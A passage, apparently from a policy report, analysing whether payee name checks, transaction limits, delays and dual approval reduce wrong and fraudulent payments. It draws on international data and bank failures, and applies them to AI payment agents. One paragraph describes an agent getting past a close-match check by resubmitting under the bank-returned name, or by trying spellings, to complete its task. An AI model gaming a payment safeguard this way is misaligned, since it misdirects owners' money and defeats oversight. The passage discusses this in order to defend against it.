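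Australia has the most informative figures on fraud. According to IT Brief Australia, the country's check applies when a customer pays someone for the first time, and the customer then decides whether to go ahead. *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026), an announcement from the service's operator, Australian Payments Plus, reports more than 150 million uses in the first year. At one financial institution, customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match", and more than 10,000 of these were going to accounts on a list kept by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange.

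Those 10,000 payments are good evidence that the check sometimes interrupts fraud, but they are less than 2 per cent of the abandoned payments. The rest would have included honest mistakes, fraud through accounts not yet on the list, and correct payments that the customer re-entered under a different name or made another way. The operator does not say how many customers saw a "no match" and paid anyway, or how many of those who abandoned the 10,000 payments later sent the money to another of the criminal's accounts.

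Customers spent about three times as long looking at a "no match" result as at a match, so at least some of them were reading the warning. Westpac, a large Australian bank, says its losses from payment redirection scams, the type most likely to produce a mismatch, fell over the year. It gives no figure, and Australian banks were introducing other measures against scams at the same time.

In Britain, losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20 to 40 per cent since the check began, according to industry figures cited by the Faster Payments operator. This is another before-and-after comparison, and it covers only some types of fraud. It can therefore overstate the benefit, because criminals who can no longer use a mismatched account may switch to stories that fit the account name. The Payment Systems Regulator has commissioned an independent evaluation of its policies on authorised push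 payment (APP) fraud, which may separate some of these effects.

### How 18 real errors produce 517 alerts

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when wrong payments are rare. Suppose a firm's agents make 10,000 payments, of which 20 have the wrong account. The check flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones:

- Wrong payments flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Correct payments flagged: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499
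- All alerts: 18 + 499 = 517

Only 18 of the 517 alerts, about one in 29, are for wrong payments, and two other wrong payments get no alert. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows how they depend on the false-alarm rate and on which payments the firm checks.

| Payments checked | Correct payments flagged | All alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 14% | 1,415 | 1.3% |
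| All 10,000 | 5% | 517 | 3.5% |
| All 10,000 | 1% | 118 | 15% |
| 1,000 to new or changed accounts | 5% | 67 | 27% |

The 14 per cent in the top row is Luxembourg's early "no match" rate. The bottom row optimistically assumes that all 20 errors are among the payments to new or changed accounts. The 5 per cent rate is also optimistic, because a firm has not yet had a chance to correct a new supplier's name. Still, checking an account when it first appears and whenever it changes catches most of the same errors with far fewer alerts. This rule also covers an agent that invents an account number for an existing supplier, because the number differs from the one on file.

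Whether reviewing the alerts is worthwhile depends on the size of the payments. If each alert takes an employee five minutes, 517 alerts take about 43 hours. If the average payment is €4,000, the review keeps €72,000 from going to the wrong accounts. If the average is €20, it saves only €360, and the firm would do better to accept the loss.

The calculation also assumes that someone investigates every alert. The German consumer federation warns that people who see too many false alarms start dismissing them, and some people in its survey admitted ignoring them. Others said a warning had caught an outdated account number or an error in a photographed invoice. If employees dismiss half the alerts without investigating, the check stops about 9 wrong payments instead of 18.

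A language model that has seen 499 harmless name mismatches in its records may treat the next one as harmless too, even though software does not get tired of alerts as people do. The payment software should therefore have a fixed rule for responding to each possible result of the name check.

### What an agent should do with each answer

Convera, a company that handles international business payments, describes its rule for uploaded payment files in *How will Verification of Payee apply to payments submitted via FX360*. Since 15 June 2026, a payment in a file proceeds automatically if the payee's name matches, closely matches or cannot be checked. If the result is "no match", Convera holds the payment and contacts the customer, who must confirm the details with the payee or the payee's bank and resubmit the payment. Convera continues to process the other payments in the file.

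The rule limits delays. At the rates in Luxembourg's early figures, it would hold 1,400 of a customer's 10,000 uploaded payments, whereas holding everything except a full match would stop 4,000. The 2,600 payments that make up the difference would be sent after an uncertain answer, with no one required to review them. That may be acceptable for a firm that chose its own suppliers and has paid them for years, but an agent that found the payee an hour ago, in an email or on a website, needs a stricter rule.

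| Answer | Convera's rule for files | A stricter rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Pay | Pay, within the spending limits |
| Close match | Pay | Pay if the difference is on a short list of harmless ones; otherwise ask a person |
| Not possible | Pay | Try again; if it still fails, treat the payee as unchecked |
| No match | Hold until the customer confirms the details | Hold until a person calls the payee on a number already on file |

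The list of harmless differences has to be narrow. "Ltd" and "Limited" mean the same thing, but Larch Joinery Ltd and Larch Joinery GmbH are different companies, and a criminal may have recently registered one of them. A bank that ignores company suffixes would report a close match in both cases.

An agent can also easily defeat the check after a close match. The bank returns the name on the account, so the agent can resubmit the payment under that name and get a full match. This doesn't show that the account belongs to the intended payee, because the agent copied the name from the bank's reply. A model might do this to finish its task, or try several spellings after a "no match". To prevent this, the payment software should take the name from the firm's own supplier records, and only a person should be able to change those records.

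When a payee's name cannot be checked, an agent should be more cautious than Convera's rule requires. If criminals learn that agents pay automatically whenever a bank fails to answer, accounts at such banks become more valuable to them. The agent could repeat the check in case the first request timed out. If that also fails, it could send a small test payment and have the supplier confirm it by phone, or it could pay by card. Version 2.0 of the European Payments Council's rules, planned to take effect in November 2027, may include more detailed reasons why a check could not be completed. Software could then distinguish a brief fault from a bank that never answers.

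EU law may soon take some of these decisions away from payers. TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees* reports that a reform agreed by EU negotiators would require payments to be rejected when the name doesn't match. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the new regulation would extend the name check to every transfer, and that a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, with a final vote due on 14 December. Mandatory rejection would stop an agent from ignoring a "no match", but it would also block the 499 correct payments in the example above until someone fixed the names, so banks would need much better matching first.

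### What agent protocols establish about the payee

A payee name check confirms the account owner's identity with the bank that holds the account. None of the main agent payment protocols includes one.

AP2 comes closest to checking the payee. A mandate lists the merchants that the user allows, and the credential provider refuses to pay anyone else. This confirms that the payee is on the list, but not that the listed merchant is the company the user meant. Suppose a user wants shoes from Alder, and her agent finds a fake shop called Alder Outlet and puts it in the mandate. If she approves the list without noticing, every later check will succeed, including the check of the merchant's signature, because the fake shop can sign its own checkout.

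Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent to the shop, but not the shop to the agent.

A card token limited to one seller gives somewhat better protection. Payment companies normally check a business's identity before they let it accept cards, so the seller is usually a known company. It may still not be the one the user had in mind. If it is not, the user can at least dispute the charge when the goods fail to arrive.

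x402 gives the weakest assurance, because the agent has only the server's word for the address. A secure web connection shows that the address came from a particular website, but not who owns it. If someone has broken into an honest seller's server and replaced its address, the agent will pay the intruder and every technical check will pass. No bank stands behind the address to answer a question about its owner.

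When an agent uses one of these protocols to start an ordinary bank transfer in Britain or the euro area, the payer's bank should still run its own name check. A stablecoin payment from a user-controlled wallet gets no such check. For regular suppliers, a firm can instead confirm the wallet address by phone before adding it to the approved-payee list. An agent that buys from a new server every few minutes has to rely on a small wallet balance to limit losses.

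### Lookalike addresses and changed invoices

An Ethereum address is "0x" followed by 40 characters. Few people compare all 40, and many wallets display only the first and last few. Criminals exploit this by generating an address that begins and ends like one the victim often pays. They then send the victim a tiny or worthless transfer from it, which puts the false address in the wallet's history. The next time the victim copies an address from the history, they may pick the false one.

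Matching the first four and last four characters of a 40-character hexadecimal address takes about 4.3 billion (16⁸) attempts. A computer that tries 100 million addresses a second would need about 43 seconds. Matching all 40 characters would take about 10⁴⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer. Software that compares the whole address with a stored copy therefore protects against lookalikes, provided the stored copy is right.

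An agent that looks up a payee's address in old transactions can be fooled by the same trick as a person. It could also get a character wrong when it writes out the address. Both problems disappear if the model never handles the address. Instead, the model outputs "supplier 17" as the payee, and ordinary software fills in the address or account number from the approved-payee list.

Whether a name check catches an altered invoice depends on where the agent gets the name. In RUSI's example, hidden text in an invoice gives an agent new bank details for a supplier. If the payment software takes the supplier's name from the firm's records and only the account number from the invoice, the check should return "no match". If the agent takes both from the invoice, the criminal can supply the account holder's real name, perhaps describing the holder as a new collection partner, and the check will return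 a match.

Firms should therefore treat any change to a stored account as a warning, whatever the name check shows. An employee can call the supplier on a phone number the firm had before the change and ask whether the change is real. Suppliers rarely change banks, so these calls take little time, and they also catch criminals who have registered a company with an almost identical name.

### A trial that would settle the question for agents

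Evidence about people may not apply to agents. An agent won't dismiss a warning out of boredom, but it may lack the vague unease that makes a customer spend three times as long on a "no match". No published study compares the outcomes of agents' payments with and without the check.

A useful trial would divide firms at random into three groups. In the first, agents would pay without a name check. In the second, agents would see the result of the check and decide what to do. In the third, payment software would apply fixed rules like those in the table above, and a person would handle the exceptions. Researchers would ask payees whether the money had arrived, because waiting for complaints would miss mistakes that nobody had noticed. They would also count correct payments that were delayed and hours of staff time.

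Wrong payments are rare, so the trial would have to be large. At the rate of 20 in 10,000 used above, it would need about 23,500 payments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would actually need more, because one wrong entry in a firm's records can misdirect many payments, so payments from the same firm are not independent.

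Banks in the euro area could not lawfully withhold the check from single payments, so a trial there could compare only the two groups that receive it. The United States, where name checks are newer, may be a better place to include a group without the check.

Fraud needs a separate test because a trial of ordinary payments might include only a few fraud attempts. Researchers could send agents staged invoices that direct payments to accounts the researchers control. The invoices would include mistyped account numbers, correct account numbers with a trading name, a criminal's account number with the real supplier's name, and new account numbers with a matching new name. Results for each type would show whether the check stops both kinds of fraud or only fraud in which the name doesn't match the account.

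## Do transaction limits and delays reduce losses?

A payee name check cannot catch a wrong amount, or a criminal whose account name fits his story. Limits and delays can reduce the loss in both cases, but a limit may fail if a fraudster or a faulty agent splits a large payment into smaller ones that add up to the same loss. A delay helps only if somebody uses it to reconsider the payment. A person who has just sent money under pressure may calm down within an hour or phone a relative, but when an agent pays, there may be nobody to reconsider.

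### Brazil's limits at night and on new devices

Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020. Within a year, robbers were kidnapping people for a few hours and making them send money from their phones. The central bank responded by limiting transfers between individuals to R$1,000 (then about $190) between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., as Máximo reported for the news agency Agência Brasil. The limit, which took effect on 4 October 2021, also covered debit cards and older kinds of bank transfer, so robbers could not avoid it by switching payment systems.

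Banco Central do Brasil applied the R$1,000 nighttime cap to the total leaving an account, so splitting a payment into smaller ones did not get around it. According to ABCD Jornal's *Limite de transação deixa de existir e horário noturno é flexibilizado* (2023), the central bank abolished the separate limit on each Pix payment in January 2023 because it reasoned that such a limit did little when customers could make several payments in a row. Under its *Instrução Normativa nº 331* (2022), banks instead set a maximum per period, which can differ between day and night.

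A kidnapper can still get around a cap on the total by holding the victim until six in the morning or by using her accounts at two banks. But he cannot make her raise the limit immediately, because banks must wait at least 24 hours before they grant an increase that a customer requests online.

A second rule deals with stolen passwords. Since 1 November 2024, a phone or computer that the customer has never used for Pix can send at most R$200 per payment and R$1,000 a day until she registers it. According to A Gazeta do Acre's *BC faz ajustes nas regras do Pix* (2024), the central bank wanted to make it harder for fraudsters to pay from their own devices. Inteligência Financeira's *Pix* reports that the limits do not apply to devices already in use, so the rule does not help a victim whose robber forces her to pay from her own phone.

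The central bank did not have to estimate the device rule's effect in advance. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto do BC 113 2024* (2024) describes the Pix rulebook as essentially a contract, and changes to it need no prior impact analysis. Fraud counts from before and after either rule would be hard to compare, because Pix use was growing quickly throughout.

### Singapore's waiting periods and locked savings

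Singapore relies more on delays. When someone activates a digital security token, which approves payments from a phone, the bank must wait 12 hours before letting large sums leave the account, according to New Straits Times' *Singapore banks to block suspicious transactions over RM82,000 in anti-scam move* (2024). A thief who has phished a customer's password and set up a token on his own phone must also wait, and the customer may notice in that time. The Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, imposes this duty and makes a bank that neglects its duties liable for the whole loss.

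Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's seven main retail banks have also rejected or delayed payments that would drain a personal account unusually fast (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025*, 2025). The rule applies to accounts with at least S$50,000 (roughly US$39,000). If a payment would bring the past 24 hours' withdrawals to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with every later payment. For example, if a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$15,000 in the afternoon, the bank rejects or holds the second payment because the total would reach S$45,000. As in Brazil, customers can't avoid the limit by splitting a large payment into smaller ones.

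Customers can cancel a held payment. If they do nothing, the bank releases it after 24 hours, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). They cannot opt out, according to *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a help page from OCBC, one of the seven banks.

Customers can also lock savings so that nobody can move them online. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), reported that 78,000 of these Money Lock accounts held S$6.6 billion by March 2024, or about S$85,000 each (*Oral reply to Parliamentary Question on Shared Responsibility Framework and Money Lock*, 2024). Caproasia relayed an official statement from early 2024 that nobody had reported a phishing or malware scam involving locked funds. This is largely to be expected, since locked money can't be moved online,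 and it doesn't show whether criminals took the same customers' unlocked money instead. For someone with an agent, the lock works like a prefunded wallet, except that the owner sets aside the money the agent can't reach.

### Did the 24-hour hold reduce losses?

The first half of 2026 was the first full half-year with the hold. Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) compares it with the first half of 2025. Scam losses fell by 17.9 per cent to S$410.6 million, and the number of cases fell by 14.4 per cent. Cases with losses of S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5 per cent. One would expect this steeper drop from a rule that protects only accounts with large balances.

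Other figures in the same report weaken that reading. The banks' hold does not cover cryptocurrency lost from victims' own wallets and accounts, yet those losses fell by 43.0 per cent. Excluding them, losses fell by only about 10 per cent. The number of scam cases had already fallen by 26.0 per cent in the first half of 2025, before the hold existed. The police credit many measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta, and do not single out the hold.

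The hold doesn't cover business accounts, so they offer a rough comparison. Losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive, almost tripled from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. But reported cases also rose by 67.9 per cent, so much of the increase probably came from more attacks. The figures as a whole are consistent with the hold working well or having no effect.

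A scam victim may not change her mind even with 24 hours to think. Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8 per cent of the reported scams, and some keep paying after their bank and family have warned them. Singapore's police can now issue orders restricting such victims' accounts, and had issued 12 by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). The police also report that criminals posing as officials still persuade victims to deposit cash at machines or hand it over in person, which a hold on transfers cannot stop.

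### India's abandoned delay and the British power to hold payments

The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more to people and small businesses. The payer's bank would provisionally debit the account, and the payer could cancel for any reason during the hour.

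RBI chose the threshold because payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 per cent of the money lost. Those shares come from a time when criminals had no reason to keep payments small. Under the proposal, a fraudster could have avoided the wait by asking for ₹90,000 in ten payments of ₹9,000. RBI acknowledged a different weakness, that a fraudster might talk payers into using their option to exempt a payee or an urgent payment.

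In November RBI dropped the compulsory delay, according to reports cited in Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Its new draft would let customers appoint a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. The bank would cancel any transfer this person did not approve within an hour. The arrangement would not cover UPI, India's most widely used instant payment system, which ordinarily limits transfers between people to ₹100,000 a day.

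*RBI draft* (MK, 2026) lists the other controls that banks would have to offer from 1 July 2027. Customers could cap each payment, the total to one payee, and the daily total on one payment channel or across all of them. They could also switch a channel off at certain hours, or use a single "Stop Switch" to block all payments except those already scheduled. These rules are still a draft, open for comment until 14 December. *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that RBI has already completed separate rules for temporary holds on money linked to suspected fraud, which take effect on the same date.

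Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) points out that the draft would also count a bank as negligent if it failed to apply a limit its customer had set. If a user capped her account at ₹5,000 a day and the bank let her agent send ₹50,000, she would have a much stronger claim against the bank under this rule.

Since 30 October 2024, banks in Britain have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty. The bank must tell the payer why, and it can use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police. The power does not cover honest mistakes, so a bank could not use it just because an agent seemed to have misplaced a decimal point.

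### Limits in the EU and the United States

Since 9 October 2025, the EU regulation that introduced the payee name check has also required euro-area banks to let customers set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day. The bank must refuse any instant transfer that would exceed the maximum, but the customer can change the maximum at any time before placing an order. If an agent has the customer's login and can complete the bank's security checks, it can raise the limit and pay a minute later. Brazil's 24-hour wait for increases prevents this. The EU limit also covers only instant transfers, so an agent whose payment is refused could send an ordinary transfer instead, which India's proposed cap across all channels would stop.

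The limits on American instant-payment networks are too high to protect most users. The Clearing House's RTP network raised its maximum from $1 million to $10 million per payment in February 2025, and the Federal Reserve's FedNow service raised its limit to the same amount that November. Banks set much lower limits for their customers, and an agent would reach those first.

### Who would cancel an agent's payment

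A delay at the payer's bank postpones when an instant transfer becomes final. During the delay, the bank has set the money aside and can still cancel the transfer without asking the recipient. When the delay ends, the payment becomes as final as any other. For an unattended agent, the delay's usefulness depends on what the bank does if nobody contacts it.

| Rule | What happens if nobody responds |
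|---|---|
| Singapore's 24-hour hold | The bank sends the money after 24 hours |
| India's one-hour delay (dropped) | The bank would have sent the money after an hour |
| Britain's hold of up to 72 hours | The bank decides whether to pay or refuse |
| India's trusted person (draft) | The bank would cancel after an hour |

Under the Singapore rule, an unattended agent's wrong payment still goes through after a one-day delay. India's trusted-person rule would stop it, but would also stop every correct payment above the threshold unless someone approved it by a deadline.

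For a delay to prevent a loss, someone who can cancel the payment must also be alerted before the delay ends. When Operator bought the eggs, the columnist got an alert on his phone, so an hour's delay would have let him cancel the order. Nik Pash learned of the Lobstar Wilde transfer from strangers who had seen it on the blockchain. They could not have seen a transfer still waiting in the wallet, so a delay would have helped only if the wallet had alerted Pash. OpenAI took three months to discover its research model's spending, far longer than any practical delay.

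A firm might discover wrong payments through reconciliation, which means comparing payments with invoices, orders and earlier payments. Suppose agents make payments at a steady rate around the clock and the firm reconciles once a day. A one-hour delay then leaves time to stop only one in 24 of the wrong payments that reconciliation can detect, a 12-hour delay half of them, and a 24-hour delay all of them. If the firm reconciles every hour, a one-hour delay leaves time to stop them all.

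Software that can compare a payment with an invoice can usually do so before the agent pays, so this check rarely requires a delay. A delay helps when a check depends on information that does not exist yet, such as a supplier's answer to a phone call, the user's reply to an alert, or another firm's report that the account belongs to a criminal. The alert should go to a person or to separate software, because an agent that has misread an invoice will probably misread it again when asked to confirm the payment.

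For a stablecoin payment, the delay has to come before the wallet signs. A smart-contract wallet can also enforce the wait on the blockchain.

### Agents under limits designed for people

Singapore's rule counts the total withdrawn, so a run of small payments can trigger it, but it still allows large losses. If a faulty agent spends S$24,000 in a day from an account with S$60,000, the bank does not hold the payments, because they total only 40 per cent of the balance. The next day the balance is S$36,000, which is below the S$50,000 minimum, so the rule no longer protects the account.

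Several agents that share an account look like one customer to the bank. If one of them uses up the daily limit, the bank will refuse a rent payment that another tries to make later that day. Software that keeps a shared budget can let agents overspend if two of them each check that $500 remains and then each send $400. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the first agent's $400 before it answers the second. Separate accounts avoid both problems and make it clear which agent to stop.

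Some limits are based on human habits. Few people make large transfers at three in the morning, but an agent may do so routinely. An agent that moves between cloud servers might look like a new device each time and repeatedly trigger Brazil's R$200 limit for new devices. According to Business Standard, India's Supreme Court has pushed for banks to identify payments that do not fit a customer's past behaviour, and that behaviour changes abruptly when a customer starts using an agent. After a few months, the agent's payments may be more regular than the customer's were, and the bank could then set a tighter limit based on the agent's record.

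### The cost of holding correct payments

In MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the minister who chairs MAS acknowledged that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate. The banks' association defends the S$50,000 threshold by saying a lower one could cause too many false alerts. Customers complained within weeks of the launch. Mondo Visione (2025) carries an official reply to two of them, one of whom wanted banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts at other banks. The association says banks cannot identify the owners of those accounts. A payee name check like Europe's could let them do so.

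The law firm Rahmat Lim passes on advice to customers to plan time-sensitive payments, such as share purchases, in advance. This works for rent, which an agent can easily send a day early, but not for a concert ticket that is about to sell out or a market report that will be out of date in an hour.

The value of a delay depends on how often payments are wrong and how often somebody notices in time. Suppose 20 payments in 10,000 are wrong, as in the name-check example, and somebody catches half of those during the delay. If the payer could not otherwise recover the money, delaying a $1,000 payment saves $1,000 × 0.002 × 0.5 = $1 on average, so the delay is worthwhile only if waiting costs less than $1. But if all 20 errors are among the 1,000 payments to new or changed accounts, delaying those payments saves an average of $10 each, and delaying the other 9,000 saves nothing.

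The best reply to the complaint about cost is that a limit or delay can vary with the payee and the payment history, so the usual sum goes to a long-standing supplier at once while a first payment to a stranger waits. Singapore's banks partly do this by exempting standing instructions and bills from recognised organisations. For safety, they do not let customers choose which payees to exempt. Similarly, only a person should be able to add a payee to an agent's exempt list, and a new entry could take 24 hours to become active, as a higher limit does in Brazil.

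An agent's track record is a weaker reason for trust than a payee's. A hundred correct $20 purchases are little evidence of how the agent will handle a $20,000 invoice, and a model update may make the old record irrelevant.

### What Singapore's threshold could reveal

Singapore's banks could measure the effect of their hold without running an experiment. A customer with S$49,000 in her account is probably much like one with S$51,000, but the hold covers only the second. If it works, average scam losses should drop just above S$50,000, but not in data from before October 2025. The result would apply only to accounts near the threshold. The banks would also need to check what happened to the held payments, including whether customers who cancelled later sent the money another way.

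India's controls will be harder to assess because customers will choose whether to use them. Cautious people will probably set the lowest limits, and they may lose less money even without limits.

To test delays on agents' payments, a wallet company could randomly assign new payees to no delay, a one-hour delay or a 24-hour delay. It would record how many wrong payments someone cancelled, what alerted them, and how much users lost because correct payments arrived late. A second trial could compare limits per payment with limits per week. To detect whether an agent was splitting large payments to stay under the per-payment limit, the company would have to total what the agent sent to each payee over the week, because a fall in the average payment could simply mean that the agent was paying more often.

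## Does a second approver catch wrong payments?

A bank that holds a payment for a day relies on somebody checking it again. Many firms require this second check through dual authorisation, in which one person enters a payment and a different person must approve it before the bank will send it. Banks apply the rule to their own transfers and offer it to business customers. An AI agent could replace the person who enters the payment.

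### How dual authorisation works

Suppose a clerk at a building firm enters a payment of £48,000 to a timber supplier. The banking software queues the payment for a manager to approve and refuses any approval from the clerk's own login. Firms usually set thresholds, so a £500 payment may need no approval and a £250,000 payment may need two approvals. If the supplier's account is new or has changed, someone also calls the supplier on a number the firm already had.

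When a clerk enters payments and a manager approves them, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice to steal. The manager may also notice an honest mistake, but only if she has something to compare the payment with. If the clerk enters £48,000 for a £4,800 invoice, the payment screen shows a plausible sum going to a familiar supplier, and the manager has to open the invoice to see the error.

Some banks use blind re-entry, in which a second person types the amount and account number from the original document without seeing the first person's entry, and software compares the two. This fails if the invoice is forged, because both people will copy the same false details. The approver then needs to check the original order or call the supplier.

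### Three people at Citibank approved the same mistake

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest due so far, which was $7.8 million according to Lake (2025) in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*.

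According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the easiest way to make the interest payment in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, while the principal, about $894 million, would go to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

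Flexcube sent principal to the lenders by default. To keep the money in the bank, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The employee who entered the transaction filled in only PRINCIPAL. Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required two more people to review it, but both the checker and the senior manager who gave final approval also believed that PRINCIPAL was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and all three expected the interest to leave.

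Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders returned the money, but managers acting for others kept about $500 million. Revlon was in such financial trouble that its loan was trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value. In 2021 a trial court let the lenders keep the money under a New York rule that can protect a creditor who receives a mistaken repayment of a debt. The appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the principal was not due until three years after the payment. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

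A fourth person reading the same three fields would probably have approved the payment too. But Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money that afternoon to cover the interest. Anyone who compared that amount with the outgoing payment would have found a gap of almost $900 million, even without knowing what the fields meant.

### Citigroup credits $81 trillion in place of $280

Citibank's parent company made a larger error in April 2024, though no money left the bank. According to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times investigation carried by The Irish Times, a sanctions filter had stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount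 field already contained 15 zeros. The employee was supposed to delete them but did not.

A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. The bank processed the payment at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed something wrong with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the payment within hours. It didn't need an outside recipient's agreement because the entry moved money only between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts. Citigroup told Lake that its other controls would have stopped the money from leaving.

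The payment screen misled two employees, and a third caught the error by looking at balances. A fixed limit in the software would have caught it earlier and with less effort, because rejecting a payment of more than 500 times Citigroup's market value of about $150 billion requires no judgement.

### Which Bangladesh Bank orders were stopped

On 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. They used a genuine operator's credentials to send the orders through SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank transfers.

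Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, found that the New York Fed initially rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the intermediary banks. The thieves added the names and sent the orders again, and five then cleared automatically.

| Orders | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About $850 million | The New York Fed reviewed them by hand and did not pay |
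| 1 | $20 million | The Fed paid, but a bank further along the route questioned a spelling mistake |
| 4 | $81 million | The money reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared |

Luck played a large part in stopping the payments. The address of the Philippine bank contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match prompted staff to look more closely at the unpaid orders, but the Fed had already paid four orders that contained the same word. The $20 million was for a Sri Lankan charity, and Daily Sabah (2016) reported that the thieves had written "fandation" for "foundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked Bangladesh Bank about it, and Bangladesh Bank stopped it.

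The pattern of orders gave a better reason for suspicion than either word. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent the Fed 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none to an individual. Then 35 arrived in about four hours, most of them to individuals. But the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns a day after payment.

The Fed tried to check with Bangladesh Bank, but it sent its questions over SWIFT, and the thieves had disabled the printer that produced the bank's SWIFT messages. Staff in Dhaka read the questions only on Saturday, then emailed and phoned the Fed using contacts that it monitored only on weekdays. A phone call to a known number on Thursday would have bypassed the thieves' malware, although someone in Dhaka would have had to answer at four in the morning. The Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders. Bangladesh Bank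 was still in court over the theft ten years later (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, New York Supreme Court, 2026).

SWIFT warned its members in May 2016 that thieves were obtaining the logins of staff who can create and approve messages. A thief who holds both logins can enter a payment and approve it without a second person checking it. An agent that has its owner's banking password can do the same. A firm should give its agent a separate login that can only enter payments.

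### How often second checkers catch errors

These cases became news because approval failed. When a manager spots an extra zero and sends the payment back, the error doesn't make the news. The Irish Times also reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 in 2023. These were wrong payments that the bank processed and then recovered, so the count leaves out errors that an approver caught in time. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, and they rarely, if ever, publish how many errors their approvers catch.

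Hospitals have studied the question much more closely, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. The task resembles a payment approval because both involve comparing a name and a quantity with an instruction.

ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from an American medication safety institute, lists studies in which a second checker caught from 15 to 100 per cent of errors. In one simulation, a second nurse caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. In another, two nurses caught every wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent for nurses checking alone. Two nurses caught only a third of the dosing errors that required a calculation, and nurses checking alone caught 9 per cent.

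Double checks look less effective in routine practice. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses almost always did one, but both nurses checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1 per cent. Usually one told the other what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and stating the dose. These compulsory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. They took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

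When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason for concern, but careful nurses may also double-check more often and make fewer mistakes anyway. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) found only three good-quality studies among 13, and only one of those three linked double checks to fewer errors.

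A randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested independent checking directly. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals handled doses with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs who checked separately caught 77.7 per cent. All the gain came from nurses with at least five years' experience. Less experienced nurses did better alone than as the first of two checkers, perhaps because they expected a colleague to catch whatever they missed.

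Even these figures may be too high for payments. The simulation contained 640 chances to catch an error in 1,160 doses, whereas the examples in earlier sections assume 20 wrong payments in 10,000. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images for objects missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

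### Two checkers who share a blind spot

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of wrong payments. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of wrong payments get past both.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of wrong payments mislead both checkers, perhaps because a field on the screen has a confusing name. Each checker still misses 10 per cent overall, so the other half of each one's misses come from the remaining 95 per cent of errors:

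- Each checker's miss rate on the remaining errors: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 5.26%
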